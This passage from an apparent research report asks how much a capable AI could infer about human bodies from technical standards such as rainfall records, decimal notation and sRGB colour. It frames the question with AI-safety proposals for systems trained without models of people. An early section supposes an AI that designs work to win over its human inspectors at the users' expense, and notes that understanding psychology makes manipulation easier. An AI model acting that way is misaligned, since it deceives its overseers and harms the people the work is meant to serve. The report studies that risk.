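# What Technical Standards Reveal About the Human Body, Senses and History

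## How a technical standard can carry facts about its makers

A technical standard is an agreed specification or a settled convention, such as the sRGB colour space, the JPEG image format, decimal notation or the QWERTY keyboard. Many standards suit human hands, eyes and ears, or machines that have since disappeared, because the people who settled them had those bodies and used those machines. Some of this fit is visible in the finished standard even where it doesn't mention people. How much a reader could infer about people from it matters for AI safety, because several researchers have proposed training AI systems on science and mathematics alone so that the systems learn little about people.

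### A rainfall record

Daily rainfall records from the United States are a simple example. When Daly, Gibson and colleagues (2007) studied them, more than 12,000 observers in the Cooperative Observer Program were reading their gauges by hand. An observer lowers a stick into a narrow tube and notes how far up the water has darkened it. The stick has a large labelled mark at every tenth of an inch, a large unlabelled mark halfway between, and small marks at the hundredths. The archive receives only a column of decimal numbers such as 0.83.

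Daly and colleagues wanted rainfall records for a weather simulator, and found patterns in them that rain could not have produced. At a station with good records, the most common amount is 0.01 inch, and larger amounts become steadily rarer. The curve has a similar shape at Bishop, in the Californian desert, which gets 4.9 inches of rain a year, and at Quillayute, in the coastal rainforest of Washington, which gets 101.9. At Cloverdale, Oregon, amounts divisible by 0.05 inch appear three to six times as often as other amounts, while a station 20 km to the south shows only a small excess. The record from Philadelphia, Mississippi, has almost no days of 0.01 inch in thirty years. The observer there also seems to have avoided amounts ending in nine, possibly by rounding up to the next tenth.

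A reader who did not know that people exist could still learn a lot from such a file. Bishop and Quillayute show the pattern of the rain itself, so the spikes at Cloverdale must come from whatever took the readings. That recorder grouped quantities in tens and split the tens in half. The Mississippi recorder treated very small amounts as nothing. Converting the files to binary would not hide any of this, since the spikes would stay at the same amounts of rain. The files do not show why the recorder used tens, though, because marks on a stick, a habit of mind or the anatomy of the observer's ancestors would each produce the same spikes.

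### Proposals for AI without human models

A human model here means any internal representation of how people think, perceive, judge or behave. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to want capable AI systems without one. The reason it develops at most length is that human models can make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good probably is good, but an AI with a model of the inspectors may have designed the system to appeal to them at the expense of the passengers.

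Kumar and Garrabrant's other reasons concern what happens when something goes wrong. A bug that reverses the sign of an objective does more damage if the objective refers to what people want than if it refers to solving puzzles. An AI that understands human psychology well can manipulate people more easily. If an AI accurately encodes human values, hostile parties have something to threaten. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might act as an agent with its own aims, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises the risk of such agents only a little.

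Evan Hubinger's 2020 STEM AI proposal turns the idea into a training plan. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing else. Such a system might predict how proteins fold and still have little ability to trick anyone. It could not help align other AI systems with people, because its own safety would depend on never thinking about people. In this report, a domain-restricted AI is any AI trained only on chosen subjects so that it learns little about people.

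Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related design, an AI that understands material objects and technology extremely well but may model minds only in a few approved ways. The entry calls this a very severe restriction, and a commenter doubts that developers would give up so much usefulness for safety. Objects and minds are also hard to separate. A keyboard is a material object, but nobody can fully explain its size or key spacing without mentioning hands.

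Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a task that looks unconnected with people reveals a little about the human motives behind it. A transit system is for human passengers, so its specification can hardly avoid including information about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer, especially if the designer tuned it to stand in for a more obviously human problem. Paul Christiano also worries that hiding a fixed set of facts is weak protection against an increasingly sophisticated learner.

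Their concession is mostly about motives, whereas technical standards have more to do with bodies and senses. This affects how much a leak matters. Knowing how many fingers people have is little help in deceiving them, though knowing which sounds they fail to notice, which audio compression formats depend on, is somewhat more useful.

Developers can already keep a chosen subject largely out of a language model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline for removing knowledge relevant to biological threats, which picks out documents with a list of blocked terms and passes them to a trained classifier. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, instead of whole documents, with medicine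 as the test subject. The method worked better as models grew, and for the largest ones it made computation 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability.

However, both methods select text by subject, so a filter for text about people would catch a psychology paper but miss the numerals in a rainfall table.

### Tables, limits and accidents

Facts about people enter technical standards by at least three routes. The reasoner is a hypothetical AI that is highly capable but has no direct information about people, and it tries to infer facts about them from technical data. It would have to treat each route differently.

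Some standards directly contain measurements of people. Colour standards rest on colour-matching functions, three curves giving the amounts of three reference lights that an average observer needs to match each wavelength. Experimenters collected the underlying data by asking people to adjust a mixture of lights. Measured tables like this are the richest source of facts about a standard's makers, since they have many entries, each given to several digits, and the pattern in the values comes from the human body. The main difficulty is recognising what the experimenters measured.

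Engineers set other standards a little beyond the limit of what people can perceive or do. A compact disc stores 44,100 samples of sound per second, enough to represent frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, which is somewhat above the highest pitch most people can hear. Someone reasoning from this standard could infer a rough upper bound on human hearing, but not how far below it the true limit lies, because the size of the margin depends on engineering, cost and taste.

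Other features of a standard are inherited accidents. The order of letters on a QWERTY keyboard took shape on nineteenth-century typewriters and outlived them because changing it would have been more trouble for typists and manufacturers than keeping it. The layout may therefore be evidence of an old machine rather than of the human body, and a reasoner could easily mistake one for the other. A single number can also have two origins. The digital audio sampling rate of 44,100 per second was set roughly by the range of human hearing, and its exact value came from the video equipment on which engineers first stored digital sound.

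### Specification, software and files

How hard the inference is also depends on what evidence the reasoner has. A written specification often leaves little to infer. The handbook for the rainfall observers tells them to remove the funnel, leave the stick in the tube for two or three seconds, and read the amount from the top of the darkened part. Anyone who understood these instructions would already know that the observer could grip things, tell dark from light and judge short intervals.

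Software that implements a standard contains its constants and procedures, but usually not the reasons for them. A program that loads the rainfall archive has to handle entries flagged as totals for more than one day, and that flag makes sense only if the recorder sometimes missed a day. In compression software, the encoder may include an elaborate model of the ear or the eye because it selects which details to discard, while the decoder only has to rebuild the sound or picture from what remains.

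A reasoner that has only files must reconstruct the standard from them before it can infer anything about the makers. But files can also show things that the specification doesn't. Preferring fives and ignoring a hundredth of an inch are not part of the handbook's procedure. They are the users' habits, and they appear only in the files. A claim that some format "reveals the human eye" therefore means little unless we know whether the reasoner has the document, the program or a folder of pictures.

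### Weighing a clue

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the arithmetic for such inferences. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If the odds on a hypothesis start at 1 to 4, and the evidence is eight times more probable under it than under its rival, the odds become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1 in favour.

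The evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 8 gives 3 bits and a ratio of 1 gives none. Bits from independent clues can be added together.

The readings in the rainfall file can quickly reveal a recorder's preference for multiples of five hundredths. Suppose a recorder picks each of these multiples four times as often as each neighbouring amount, which is within the range that Daly and colleagues found at Cloverdale. One amount in five is such a multiple, so, ignoring the gentle slope of the curve, these amounts make up half of this recorder's readings, compared with a fifth for a recorder without the habit. A reading of 0.85 is therefore 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely from a recorder with the habit, which is about 1.3 bits of evidence for it. A reading of 0.83 is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely, or about −0.7 bits. If the habit is real, the average gain is 0.32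 bits per reading. Over a hundred rainy days, that adds up to about 32 bits, a likelihood ratio of more than four billion to one.

The same likelihood ratio can serve as a test for training data. In *Side-channels*, Davidad sets conditions for keeping an AI ignorant of particular facts, such as those of human psychology or biochemistry. One condition is that the AI's training inputs should be "just as likely" in a universe with quite different makers, such as one where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early and superseded picture of the atom. The inputs must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between that universe and ours. The sequence of prime numbers passes. The same sequence in decimal numerals may not, since octopuses might not count in tens. An accurate table of the light that atoms emit also fails, because of the difference in physics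 rather than anatomy, so the condition taken in full would exclude much of science.

A reasoner cannot start this arithmetic until it knows what a number measures. Grounding is the link between a number in a standard and a physical quantity such as a wavelength, a frequency or an angle. The 44,100 in the header of an audio file is a clue about ears only if the reasoner can connect it to samples per second, and can connect the second to something in nature, such as the caesium radiation that defines it. An AI trained on physics could do this, but one trained only on pure mathematics could not.

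### Traits that evolutionary theory cannot predict

A contingent trait is one that could easily have been different in an equally intelligent species, because it depends on accidents of descent or history. Someone reasoning from evolutionary theory might expect toolmakers to be able to grip things and sense objects at a distance, but the theory does not determine how many fingers they have or how many types of receptor are in their eyes.

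A trait that theory cannot predict can still be inferred from an artefact. In Bayes' rule, theory supplies the prior odds, while the artefact supplies the likelihood ratio, which depends on how strongly the trait shaped the artefact. For example, a footprint indicates a particular walker's shoe size fairly well, even though no theory of walking could predict it.

Suppose theory leaves sixteen values of some trait equally likely, so that the odds of the true one are 1 to 15. A clue eight times more probable under the true value than under any other raises those odds to 8 to 15, a probability of about 35 per cent. A second independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 81 per cent, and a third to 97 per cent. Standards add the most information about contingent traits, because a reasoner could have guessed the predictable ones without them.

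Any one clue can provide only a limited amount of evidence. Even a reasoner that wasted none, like the civilisation in Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, could learn no more about a standard's makers from a number than their choice of it revealed. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five species without ten fingers would use base ten anyway. The likelihood ratio that decimal notation gives for ten fingers over any other number could not exceed 5, or 2.3 bits. Reading a million more decimal files would not raise that limit, because they all repeat a single ancient choice. The Cloverdale records are different because the observer made a new rounding decision each time it rained.

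## Counting in tens and the number of human fingers

Decimal notation is probably the most widespread human convention in technical data, and people usually explain it by the fact that humans have ten fingers. A reasoner can easily discover from a data set that its makers counted in tens, but inferring that they had ten fingers is much harder.

### Finding the base in binary data

Like the spikes in the rainfall records, other preferences for round numbers survive conversion to binary. Programmers often tell a calculation to stop once the error falls below a thousandth or a millionth, manufacturers sell packs of 500 or 1,000, and people round measurements to the nearest hundred. The number 1,000 does not look especially round in binary, where it is 1111101000, but a reasoner could still notice that it appeared in a file far more often than 998 or 1,003.

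Fractions also show which base people count in. One tenth is 0.1 in base ten, but in base sixteen it is the endless 0.19999…, according to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, and its binary form is also endless. Computers cut such numbers off after a fixed number of digits. A reasoner that found a file of these truncated fractions could look for a multiplier that turned them into whole numbers. Multiplying a rainfall reading of 0.83 inch by 100 gives 83, whereas multiplying it by 64 gives 53.12 and by 144 gives 119.52.

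Unit prefixes are another clue. *Typology of Numeral Systems*, by the linguist Comrie, lists kilo-, mega-, giga- and so on, each a thousand times the one before, and notes that the kilobyte is an exception because it can mean 1,024 bytes. A power of two suits a binary machine, but 512 or 4,096 would have worked just as well. Whoever chose 1,024 seems to have wanted the power of two closest to a thousand.

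A simple test for the base is to try several candidates and see which makes the values roundest. Write each value in base b and count the zeros at the end. Among whole numbers that have no connection with b, about one in b ends in at least one zero, one in b² ends in at least two, and so on. Each final zero is therefore worth log₂ b bits, and a base's score is:

score(b) = total number of final zeros in base b × log₂ b

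Each value would add log₂ b / (b − 1) bits on average by chance alone. A made-up example is a set of ten package sizes in grams: 100, 200, 250, 500, 750, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000.

| Base tried | Final zeros | Score in bits | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 69.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5 | 15.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 23 | 76.4 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
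| 16 | 2 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 43.2 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Base ten fits the sizes best. Base five fits almost as well, because every power of ten is also a multiple of the same power of five, but it doesn't explain why all ten sizes are even. Someone who rounded only to multiples of five or twenty-five would produce an odd number about half the time, so the chance of ten even sizes in a row would be about 1 in 1,024.

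The test can fail if someone has converted the units. A 500-gram pack weighs about 17.6 ounces, which isn't a round number in any base. But ratios stay the same, so the pack still weighs a tenth as much as the 5,000-gram one. Many industrial products come in sizes from a Renard series, such as 10, 16, 25, 40, 63 and 100, where each size is about 1.6 times the one before and the pattern starts again after a factor of ten. A reasoner could find that repetition in any units.

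A large collection of data would contain several number bases. Whitman (2025) argues in *Countless ways to count* that many of them persist for practical reasons. Traders without an accurate set of weights could halve and double the ones they had, which led to units in ratios of 8 and 16. A dozen items divide evenly in more ways than ten do, and they pack neatly in three rows of four. Computers use binary because their logic gates are either on or off. A reasoner would have to decide which of these numbers, if any, came from a body. Ten is a good candidate partly because its popularity is hard to explain by trade, where it is a poor choice because halving it twice gives a fraction.

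### Other bases among people with ten fingers

Languages offer the best available test of whether ten-fingered people count in tens. Comrie's *Numeral Bases* classifies 196 languages by how they build larger number words. Mandarin is decimal, for instance, because its word for 26 is "two-ten-six". *A phylogenetic analysis of numeral anchor choice* (Verkerk, Castillo Atehortua and Rzymski, 2025) reports a larger count from Grambank, a database of language structures. *Decimal systems around the world* (Koile and Blasi, 2025) gives figures from Numeralbank, a database of number words.

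| Collection | Languages | Base 10 | Base 20 | Base 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comrie's sample | 196 | 125 (64%) | 42 (21%) | no separate count |
| Grambank | 2,189 | 1,234 (56%) | 271 (12%) | 386 (18%) |
| Numeralbank | 2,577 | 1,712 (66%) | 326 (13%) | 465 (18%) |

Of the 42 base-20 languages in the first row, 22, such as Basque, switch to base 10 for the hundreds. The rest of that sample consists of 20 languages whose number words stop at around 20 or earlier, five with some other base, and four that count along the body without a base.

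All these figures depend on labels that specialists dispute. Bender, Pelland and colleagues describe a workshop at which researchers disagreed over whether certain systems were base 5, base 10 or base 20, and a few argued for all three at once. Supyire, a language of Mali, shows how this can happen, because its expression for 399 means four eighties, three twenties, ten, five and four. Many base-5 languages are also less of an exception than they appear. Strictly, a base needs special words for its powers, so a base-5 language should have one for 25, but linguists often apply the label to any language that builds six to nine out of five. In Didinga, an African language that Koile and Blasi classify as decimal, 17 is "ten five-two". Using five in this way fits the finger explanation as well as counting in tens does.

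Even so, people with ten fingers have also counted in many other bases. Comrie's examples include Northern Pame in Mexico, with base 8 (27 is "three eight three"); Birom in Nigeria, with base 12; Kanum in Indonesian Papua, with base 6; Ngiti in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with base 32; and Ekari, also in Indonesian Papua, with base 60. Some bases other than ten can also come from the body. Speakers of some Californian languages arrived at eight by counting the spaces between the fingers. The four fingers of one hand, without the thumb, have 12 segments, and the fingers and toes together make 20. Comrie suspects that most of the higher bases arose in trade.

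Speakers of Kobon, in the highlands of New Guinea, count on much more of the body. They start at the left little finger, reach the shoulder at 10 and the hollow above the breastbone at 12, and then go down the right arm to the little finger at 23. The count can then go back the other way, so the word for "shoulder" may mean 10, 14, 33 or 37. If the Kobon had written the world's technical standards, someone who inferred the number of human fingers from the counting system might wrongly conclude that it was 23.

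Counting on the fingers does not by itself produce a base either. *Handy numerals* (Dudojć, Bender and Anceschi, 2025) examined 480 systems for showing numbers with the body. In 80 per cent of them, no number serves as a building block for larger ones. Of the 90 systems with a main building block, 46 have ten, 25 have five, seven have twenty and two have twelve. Ten and five are common, as anatomy would suggest. People can also count to 99 on two hands using Chisanbop, a finger-calculating method that Pelland describes in *A glossary for the cross-disciplinary study of numerals*. Each right finger is worth 1 and the right thumb 5, while each left finger is worth 10 and the left thumb 50.

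### The dispute over the finger explanation

The glossary and several of these studies belong to a 2025 theme issue of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions B*. Its editors, Pelland, Greenhill and colleagues, complain in *A solid base for scaling up* (2025) that researchers make sweeping claims about the origins of bases but rarely examine those claims. The finger explanation is an old claim of this kind. Verkerk and colleagues summarise it and cite a different view from a 2003 work by Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who studies numerals. They also list his article in the theme issue among works that favour the finger explanation, so the disagreement seems to be one of degree.

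Chrisomalis disputes a direct link between hands and written numbers. People who invent a notation already speak a language with number words, and they take their base from those words. The Maya wrote numbers in base 20 and the Babylonians in base 60, although both had ten fingers. Ten fingers may still be the remote cause of decimal number words, but their link to the written numerals in a technical file is even less direct.

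Number words also have rival explanations. Koile and Blasi mention communication, cognition and cultural transmission alongside anatomy. In *Recursive numeral systems optimize the trade-off*, Denić and Szymanik explain the structure of numeral systems as a balance between having few basic words and keeping the compound ones simple. Verkerk and colleagues allow that ten may be "a practical and cognitively attractive anchor", meaning a convenient number to build others from. If that is the main reason ten is so widely used, creatures with different hands might choose it too.

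Surveying more languages cannot decide between these explanations, because there is no population of twelve-fingered people to compare with ten-fingered ones.

### From base ten to ten fingers

By Bayes' rule, how strongly decimal notation suggests ten fingers depends on the missing comparison. Let f be the probability that a species with ten fingers ends up with decimal notation, and q the probability that a species with some other number does. The likelihood ratio in favor of ten fingers is then f/q.

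The language counts suggest that f is about 0.6, although a share of languages is only a rough guide to which notation a whole species would end up with. The value of q is an assumption. If evolutionary theory also leaves totals of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 fingers equally likely, the prior odds on ten are 1 to 5.

| Assumed q | Likelihood ratio | Evidence in bits | Probability of ten fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
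| 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 5 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 10 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 0.02 | 30 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 5.9 | 92% |

Decimal notation could be anything from no evidence to strong evidence that its users have ten fingers, and the human record is compatible with either extreme. If people count in tens because of their fingers, species with a different number of fingers would presumably count on those, and would use ten about as rarely as people use 8 or 12. In Numeralbank, all bases other than 5, 10 and 20 together make up 3 per cent of languages, which would put q at perhaps 0.02. But if ten suits any mind that needs to learn and remember number words, q could be as high as f, and decimal notation would be no evidence about hands.

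A reasoner that could not choose between these two accounts should average their values of q, not the resulting probabilities of 17 and 86 per cent. If the accounts are equally likely, the average q is 0.31, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.9 and the probability of ten fingers is 28 per cent. A serious possibility that ten is generally convenient therefore makes counting in tens much weaker evidence of ten fingers. The value of f matters less. With q at 0.06, lowering f from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the probability from 67 to 57 per cent.

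The calculation also assumes that the reasoner knows to look for fingers. Crabs have ten legs, and squid have eight arms and two tentacles, so an intelligent descendant of either might count in tens because of its limbs. A preference for fives within the tens, like the Oregon rainfall observer's, could suggest two groups of five, but it could equally come from splitting ten in half, as people do with most quantities.

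### One historical choice

Most decimal languages, like most decimal files, are not independent evidence of how many fingers humans have. According to Verkerk and colleagues, linguists can trace decimal numerals back to the ancestors of the Indo-European, Austronesian, Uralic and Bantu languages, so most of today's speakers of those languages inherited the system. Other peoples borrowed it. Comrie reports that people in Mesoamerica counted largely in twenties before the Spanish conquest, and that many of the region's languages later adopted the Spanish word for 100 and, with it, a decimal way of forming the hundreds. He considers non-decimal numeral systems even more endangered than the languages that use them.

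Koile and Blasi found decimal systems in 110 language families, which suggests that people began counting in tens more than once, though contact between families makes it hard to say how often. A reasoner with only technical data would not see this variety, because the digits 0 to 9 in modern science come from a single lineage, which began in India and reached Europe through the Arabic-speaking world. Other notations died out or survive mainly outside science. Chrisomalis writes in *Numerical Notation* that people now see far more written numbers in a lifetime than sunsets, songs or smiles. Language models trained on text full of these numerals have formed base-ten representations.

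If q is 0.06, decimal notation gives a likelihood ratio of 10. A reasoner that mistakenly counted three data sets as three separate clues would get a ratio of 1,000 and a probability above 99 per cent, instead of the correct 67 per cent.

People could also have settled on a different base. During the nineteenth-century arguments over the metric system, Whitman writes, some of its English-speaking opponents proposed changing the number system to match their weights and measures. The philosopher Herbert Spencer wanted base 12, and others wanted 8 or 16. If one of these bases had been adopted worldwide, the number system would now be misleading evidence of how many fingers people have.

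If dozens of isolated peoples had each settled on counting in tens, that would show that something about humans favoured ten, but not whether it was the hand or the mind.

### Bernard Oliver's six-fingered aliens

The same inference has been made in the opposite direction in discussions of messages from other planets. After a 1961 conference on the subject at Green Bank, Bernard Oliver, one of the participants, made up a message of the kind that aliens might send. The cryptologist Callimahos explains how to read it in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The message has 1,271 binary digits, the product of the primes 31 and 41, so there are only two rectangles to try. Arranging the digits in 31 rows of 41 produces a picture of a sun with eight planets, some atoms, and a pair of two-legged beings. One of the female figure's hands points to the number six in binary. Callimahos suggests this may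 mean that the beings have six fingers on each hand, and concludes that their number system is "probably to the base 12".

Inferring a base from hands requires only f, the chance that a species counts by the number of its fingers. If Oliver's aliens resembled people in this respect, "probably" would be about right. Inferring hands from a base also requires q and a prior, so the inference from decimal files is much less secure. For example, the numbers in Oliver's message are in binary because binary suits a radio signal, and a reader who inferred anatomy from the notation would have wrongly concluded that the senders had one finger on each hand.

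Callimahos also composed a mock message that uses 32 arbitrary symbols to gradually teach the recipient arithmetic and then a language he calls Venerean. The imaginary senders use decimal notation, but he doesn't explain why. A recipient who inferred from the notation that the sender had ten fingers would be right about Callimahos, though not necessarily about the senders he imagined.

### Why people have five digits on each hand

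Fossils show how easily the number of fingers could have been different. *Acanthostega*, one of the earliest known vertebrates with digits instead of fins, lived about 365 million years ago and had eight digits on each front limb. Its relative *Ichthyostega* had seven on each hind limb, and *Tulerpeton*, slightly later, had six. Five became the usual number only in later lineages, and many of their descendants have since lost some digits. Frogs have four on each front foot, and horses walk on one digit per foot.

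Human ancestors therefore had five digits per limb hundreds of millions of years before any of them made a tool. A hand with four or six fingers can also hold a hammer. If the successors of *Acanthostega* had kept its eight digits, a toolmaker with eight fingers on each hand might well count in sixteens. Programmers already use base sixteen as a shorthand for binary, so someone studying that species would have to work out whether it used base sixteen because of its hands or its computers.

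## RGB colour and the three cone types of the human eye

A digital photograph usually stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue light, because the human eye has three types of receptor for daylight colour. This link is much closer than the one between decimal notation and fingers, because the standards for digital colour are based on laboratory measurements of what people see, published as tables. How much a reasoner could learn about the eye depends mainly on whether it has those tables or only the pictures.

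### From a spectrum to three responses

A light's spectrum is its power at each wavelength. People see wavelengths from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres (nm). Describing a spectrum over that range in steps of 5 nm takes 61 numbers, which the eye reduces to three.

In daylight, people see colour with cells in the retina called cones. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, describe three types, L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths, though their ranges overlap widely. A photon's wavelength affects the chance that a cone will absorb it, but not how the cone responds once it has. A dim light at one wavelength can therefore have the same effect on a cone as a bright light at another. Because a single cone cannot distinguish wavelength from brightness, colour vision depends on comparing the responses of all three types.

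Let P(λ) be the power of a light at wavelength λ, and let l(λ), m(λ) and s(λ) be the sensitivities of the cones. Adding up over all wavelengths gives the three responses:

L = Σ P(λ) l(λ)

M = Σ P(λ) m(λ)

S = Σ P(λ) s(λ)

Two lights that produce the same responses in the L, M and S cones look identical, even if their spectra are very different. Colour scientists call such lights metamers, and every colour screen depends on them. A screen can match the yellow of a lemon by mixing red and green light, although the mixture may contain almost no light at the wavelengths that look yellow on their own.

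Daylight colour vision relies on three types of cone, but the retina also contains rods, which people use in dim light.

### The experiments of Wright and Guild

In the 1920s nobody could measure the sensitivity of a human cone directly, so W. D. Wright at Imperial College London and John Guild at the National Physical Laboratory recorded which lights people could not tell apart. Each observer looked at a small patch of light with a single wavelength in one half and a mixture of red, green and blue light in the other, and adjusted the mixture until the two halves looked the same. Wright's patch was about two degrees across, the width of two fingernails at arm's length, so its image fell on the centre of the retina, where there are no rods.

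For most wavelengths, no mixture of the three lights was vivid enough to match. The observer then had to move one of them to the other half, and the experimenters recorded its amount as negative. Negative amounts arise because the sensitivities of the cones overlap, so no real red, green or blue light stimulates only one type of cone.

In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French initials) defined the colour-matching functions of a "standard observer" by combining results from 17 people, ten tested by Wright and seven by Guild. Wright had used lights of 650, 530 and 460 nm, while Guild had put coloured filters in front of white lamps. Guild found the two sets of results almost identical once they were converted to the same three lights, at 700, 546.1 and 435.8 nm. Broadbent retraces how these matches became a standard in *Calculation from the original experimental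 data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*.

The tables look more exact than the experiments were. Guild's list had an entry every 5 nm from 380 to 780 nm, but he had measured only 36 wavelengths and filled in the others by drawing curves. One of Wright's figures contained a numerical error. Nobody published the smoothed averages used to make the final tables, and Broadbent suspects that Guild was working hastily before the 1931 meeting.

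A more serious problem was that both men had published only the proportions of the three lights, not their absolute power. The CIE therefore assumed that a weighted sum of the three functions would equal V(λ), a curve it had adopted in 1924 for how bright each wavelength looks. Brainard and Stockman report that this curve is far too low at short wavelengths. A reasoner that trusted the 1931 tables would therefore underestimate people's sensitivity to violet and deep blue light, and would have no way of knowing that the CIE's assumption caused the error.

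The CIE also published the functions in a second form, called X, Y and Z. These are weighted sums of the original three, chosen to avoid negative numbers and to make the Y function equal to V(λ). No real lights correspond to X, Y and Z, but most colour standards use these coordinates.

### Later revisions

In 1951 Deane Judd raised the 1924 brightness curve below 460 nm and recalculated the tables. Vision scientists still use a later version of his correction, although the CIE never made it official. W. S. Stiles and J. M. Burch avoided the 1924 curve by measuring the power of the lights. They tested ten observers with a two-degree patch and then, in work published in 1959, 49 observers with a ten-degree patch. The CIE based a second standard observer, for larger patches, mainly on the ten-degree results.

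Observers with normal colour vision also differ. When Wright's ten observers matched a standard white light, the share of red in their mixtures ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. Much of this variation comes from a yellow pigment in front of the central retina. According to Brainard and Stockman, its peak optical density varies between people from zero to about 1.2, and at 1.2 only about 6 per cent of the light at 460 nm gets through. The lens also yellows with age. The standard observer is an average, so it may not describe any particular person well.

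More recently, the CIE has endorsed direct estimates of the cone sensitivities (Stockman and Rider, 2023, *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*). CIE (2024) sets out a plan for a complete colour system that is based on these estimates and allows for age and individual differences. The 1931 functions are still an international standard (ISO/CIE, 2019), which is now due for revision. Replacing them will be slow because so many instruments and so much existing data depend on them.

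### From the tables to a pixel

The usual colour standard for web images is sRGB, which Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft proposed in 1996. Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996), in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, fitted it to the average computer monitor of the time, a cathode-ray tube. They took its red, green and blue from the standard for high-definition television. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* entry lists the resulting coordinates:

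| Light | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Green | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Blue | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| White (D65) | 0.3127 | 0.3290 |

Here x is X/(X + Y + Z) and y is Y/(X + Y + Z), so the coordinates describe a colour regardless of its intensity. D65 is the CIE's standard for average daylight.

The television standard, ITU's *Parameter values for the HDTV standards for production and international programme exchange* (2015), also contains a brightness formula:

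Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

Y is the brightness of the mixture by the 1931 definition, where R, G and B are amounts of light from 0 to 1. Green light at full strength contributes about ten times as much to Y as blue light at full strength. The television standard applies the same weights to values that have already been adjusted by a curve for storage, so the result is only an approximate brightness. JPEG uses a similar formula to separate brightness from colour.

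Anyone with the coordinates can calculate the weights, because only one combination of the three lights produces the specified white. The weights must add up to 1, and the values of x/y, multiplied by the weights, must add up to the x/y of white:

0.2126 × 1.939 + 0.7152 × 0.5 + 0.0722 × 2.5 = 0.950 = 0.3127/0.3290

A similar equation for z/y, where z is 1 − x − y, gives the remaining unknown. The brightness formula therefore adds no evidence for a reasoner that already has the coordinates. Without the coordinates, the formula is hard to interpret because each weight combines the eye's sensitivity to a light with the amount of that light in white.

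Before storing a colour, software passes each amount of light C through a curve:

C′ = 12.92 C, if C is at most 0.0031308

C′ = 1.055 C^(1/2.4) − 0.055, if C is larger

It then multiplies C′ by 255 and rounds the result to a whole number. A stored value of 128 represents only about 22 per cent of the maximum light. Compared with an even scale, the steps are about 13 times finer near black and 2.3 times coarser near white.

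This curve suits both the cathode-ray tube and the human eye, so it could easily mislead someone reasoning from it. The light from a cathode-ray tube rises roughly as the 2.2 power of the signal, which Stokes and colleagues attribute to the design of the electron gun. Tests at Hewlett-Packard on many brands of monitor found an average of 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The storage curve approximately cancels this effect. People are also better at seeing small differences between dark shades than between light ones. Stokes and colleagues calculate that a middle grey would have the value 46 on a scale proportional to light intensity, which leaves so few values for darker shades that people would see bands in smooth shadows. Flat screens have no electron gun, but they still accept images with the same curve.

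### What the files and the specification reveal

A reasoner with only uncompressed pixel files could soon discover that the numbers come in threes, because a value usually resembles the one three places later more closely than its immediate neighbours. If it also knew that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, it could infer that the channel in which a clear sky is brightest relative to clouds probably records the shortest wavelengths. It might be able to order the channels by wavelength this way, but it would still know very little about the receptors in the eye that the channels were chosen to suit.

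The sRGB specification would add less than its precise numbers suggest, because a pair such as (0.64, 0.33) has no units and infinitely many spectra share it. This causes difficulties even for display engineers who have the tables. *Spectral Definition of Standard Color Space Primaries for Display* (2025) points out that nobody can convert the standard colours exactly for an observer with different colour-matching functions, because the colours come without spectra. A reasoner without the tables could not connect the coordinates with light at all.

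A few other entries in the specification do have physical units. White has a brightness of 80 candelas per square metre, and the light in the room is 64 lux. Stokes and colleagues describe the room as dim, at least ten times darker than average outdoor conditions. A reasoner that knew how the units are defined could guess that the makers often looked at pictures indoors.

### The unknown matrix

The CIE tables relate RGB colours to wavelengths and show which lights look the same to an average observer, but they do not fully specify how each type of cone responds to light.

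Call the three colour-matching functions r(λ), g(λ) and b(λ). When the two halves of the patch look the same, each type of cone must be responding equally to both. If the L cones' responses to one unit of the red, green and blue lights are l₁, l₂ and l₃, and the other cones have similar coefficients, then at every wavelength:

l(λ) = l₁ r(λ) + l₂ g(λ) + l₃ b(λ)

m(λ) = m₁ r(λ) + m₂ g(λ) + m₃ b(λ)

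s(λ) = s₁ r(λ) + s₂ g(λ) + s₃ b(λ)

The tables contain r, g and b, but none of the nine coefficients. Put the coefficients in a 3×3 matrix A, the three table values in a column c(λ), and the three cone sensitivities in a column k(λ). The equations become:

k(λ) = A c(λ)

Now take any other 3×3 matrix B that has an inverse, and imagine an eye with the sensitivities k*(λ) = B k(λ). For this eye:

k*(λ) = B A c(λ)

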